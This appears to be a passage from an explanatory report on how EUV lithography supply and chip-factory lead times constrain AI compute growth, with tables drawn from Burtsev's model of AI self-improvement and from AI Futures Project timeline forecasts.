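ASML plans to increase output by about 30% in 2028, to around 110 machines. A speed-up as large as the wartime ones, starting in 2029, would raise output to 200–315 machines that year. Chipmakers could then print at most 210–245 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030, compared with 185 under ASML's existing plans. Most of the benefit would come after 2030. These estimates may be optimistic, because wartime governments could convert car factories to make aircraft, whereas no other industry has idle equipment for making EUV mirrors.

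### When software gets ahead of hardware

Slow factories matter more if AI software improves quickly. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models an AI that helps to develop its successors. Each improvement makes further research more productive, but further improvements also become harder to find. The model divides the first effect by the second:

R = gain in research productivity ÷ increase in difficulty

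R is the size of an AI improvement relative to the one that led to it. If R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round of development, while below 1 the effect fades. More computing power can speed up research without changing R, so fast progress alone doesn't show that AI improvement has become self-amplifying.

Computing power is a separate limit in the model. Burtsev defines headroom as the computing power available when the software is good enough for AGI, divided by the amount that AGI needs. The example assumes that superintelligence, which performs far better than AGI, needs 100 times as much computing power, and that the supply grows by about 28% a year (a continuous rate of 0.25). Burtsev chose these numbers for illustration, not as estimates.

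The wait for enough computing power for superintelligence, counted from the moment the software is ready for AGI, is

waiting time = ln(100 ÷ headroom) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

The first row of the table uses Burtsev's growth rate. The second uses the lower end of the growth in gigawatts that Patel thinks EUV machines allow, and the third uses the recent growth in new AI computing capacity.

| Yearly growth in computing power | Headroom 8 | Headroom 2 | Headroom 0.75 |
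|---|---|---|---|
| × 1.28 | 10.1 years | 15.6 years | 19.6 years |
| × 1.6 | 5.4 years | 8.3 years | 10.4 years |
| × 2.5 | 2.8 years | 4.3 years | 5.3 years |

In the scenario Burtsev uses for this example, software alone takes 11.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. With headroom of 8, computing power is ready in time. With headroom of 2, AGI arrives on schedule, but superintelligence comes about four years late. With headroom of 0.75, AGI comes a little over a year late and superintelligence nearly eight years late.

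Burtsev's fastest scenario needs less than half a year of software progress between the two stages. Limited computing power would then cause a delay in every cell of the table. An AI that improved that quickly would have a strong reason to work on chip designs and factories, but would have to wait years for most of the results.

Software may also reduce the need for hardware. If better methods cut the computing power superintelligence needs from 100 times what AGI needs to 10 times, then with headroom of 8 and Burtsev's growth rate, the wait would fall from ten years to less than one.

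But developers need computing power to find better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the extreme case, in which the quality of AI software depends only on the compute available for experiments. If A is the quality of the software, E the compute for experiments, and β and λ fixed numbers, then

growth of A in the long run = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

In the model, halving the growth of compute therefore also halves the growth of software quality and the growth in the length of the tasks AI can complete. The model leaves out the possibility that millions of AI researchers could choose better experiments and learn more from the same chips. But if its assumption is even partly right, long lead times for factories would slow progress in software as well as hardware.

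### What the AI Futures Project assumes about compute

Some of the most prominent forecasts of very fast AI progress do not rely on faster chip production. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

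One of their methods reuses the group's existing model and keeps only the simulated futures that match the recent speed-up in AI research. According to the previous version, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), that model includes trends in compute but leaves out the automation of hardware research and any unprecedented speed-up in making chips. As of August, the model's input data dated from the previous December, and Halstead had since come to expect more investment in AI.

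The forecasters use their own judgment to correct for the model's omission of AI's effect on hardware. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland shortens the model's estimate of how long AI takes to go from automating coding to beating top experts at everything, mainly because AI could also speed up hardware research, chip production and the rest of the economy. In each simulation, Halstead caps that period at two, five or ten years or leaves it uncapped, with equal probability for each of the four options. These corrections shorten the slowest scenarios but hardly affect those in which software progress alone brings AI to that level within a year or two.

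*Compute Forecast*, part of Europe 2031's scenario about Europe's place in AI, predicts that growth in the world's AI compute, measured in gigawatts, will slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold a year by 2031. The main reason is the limited supply of EUV lithography machines. The forecast's assumptions are in line with those of a new AI Futures forecast that had not yet been published, so AI Futures probably expects slower growth too. Epoch AI also predicts a slowdown but attributes it to investors waiting for returns.

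Under these assumptions, the world's AI computing capacity would grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 by 2031. About 75 gigawatts would be added in the last year, well below the roughly 100 gigawatts of chips that EUV machines could print if half of them were used for AI. The forecast therefore allows for other shortages, such as memory and packaging, and for AI to ease them.

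Whether AI could shorten these lead times matters little for a forecast for 2027, because nearly every chip running that year will come from a fab that already exists. If AI could speed up construction from the start of 2028, a fab begun then on the 26-month schedule above would reach full output in the spring of 2030, provided its owner had already ordered the EUV machines.
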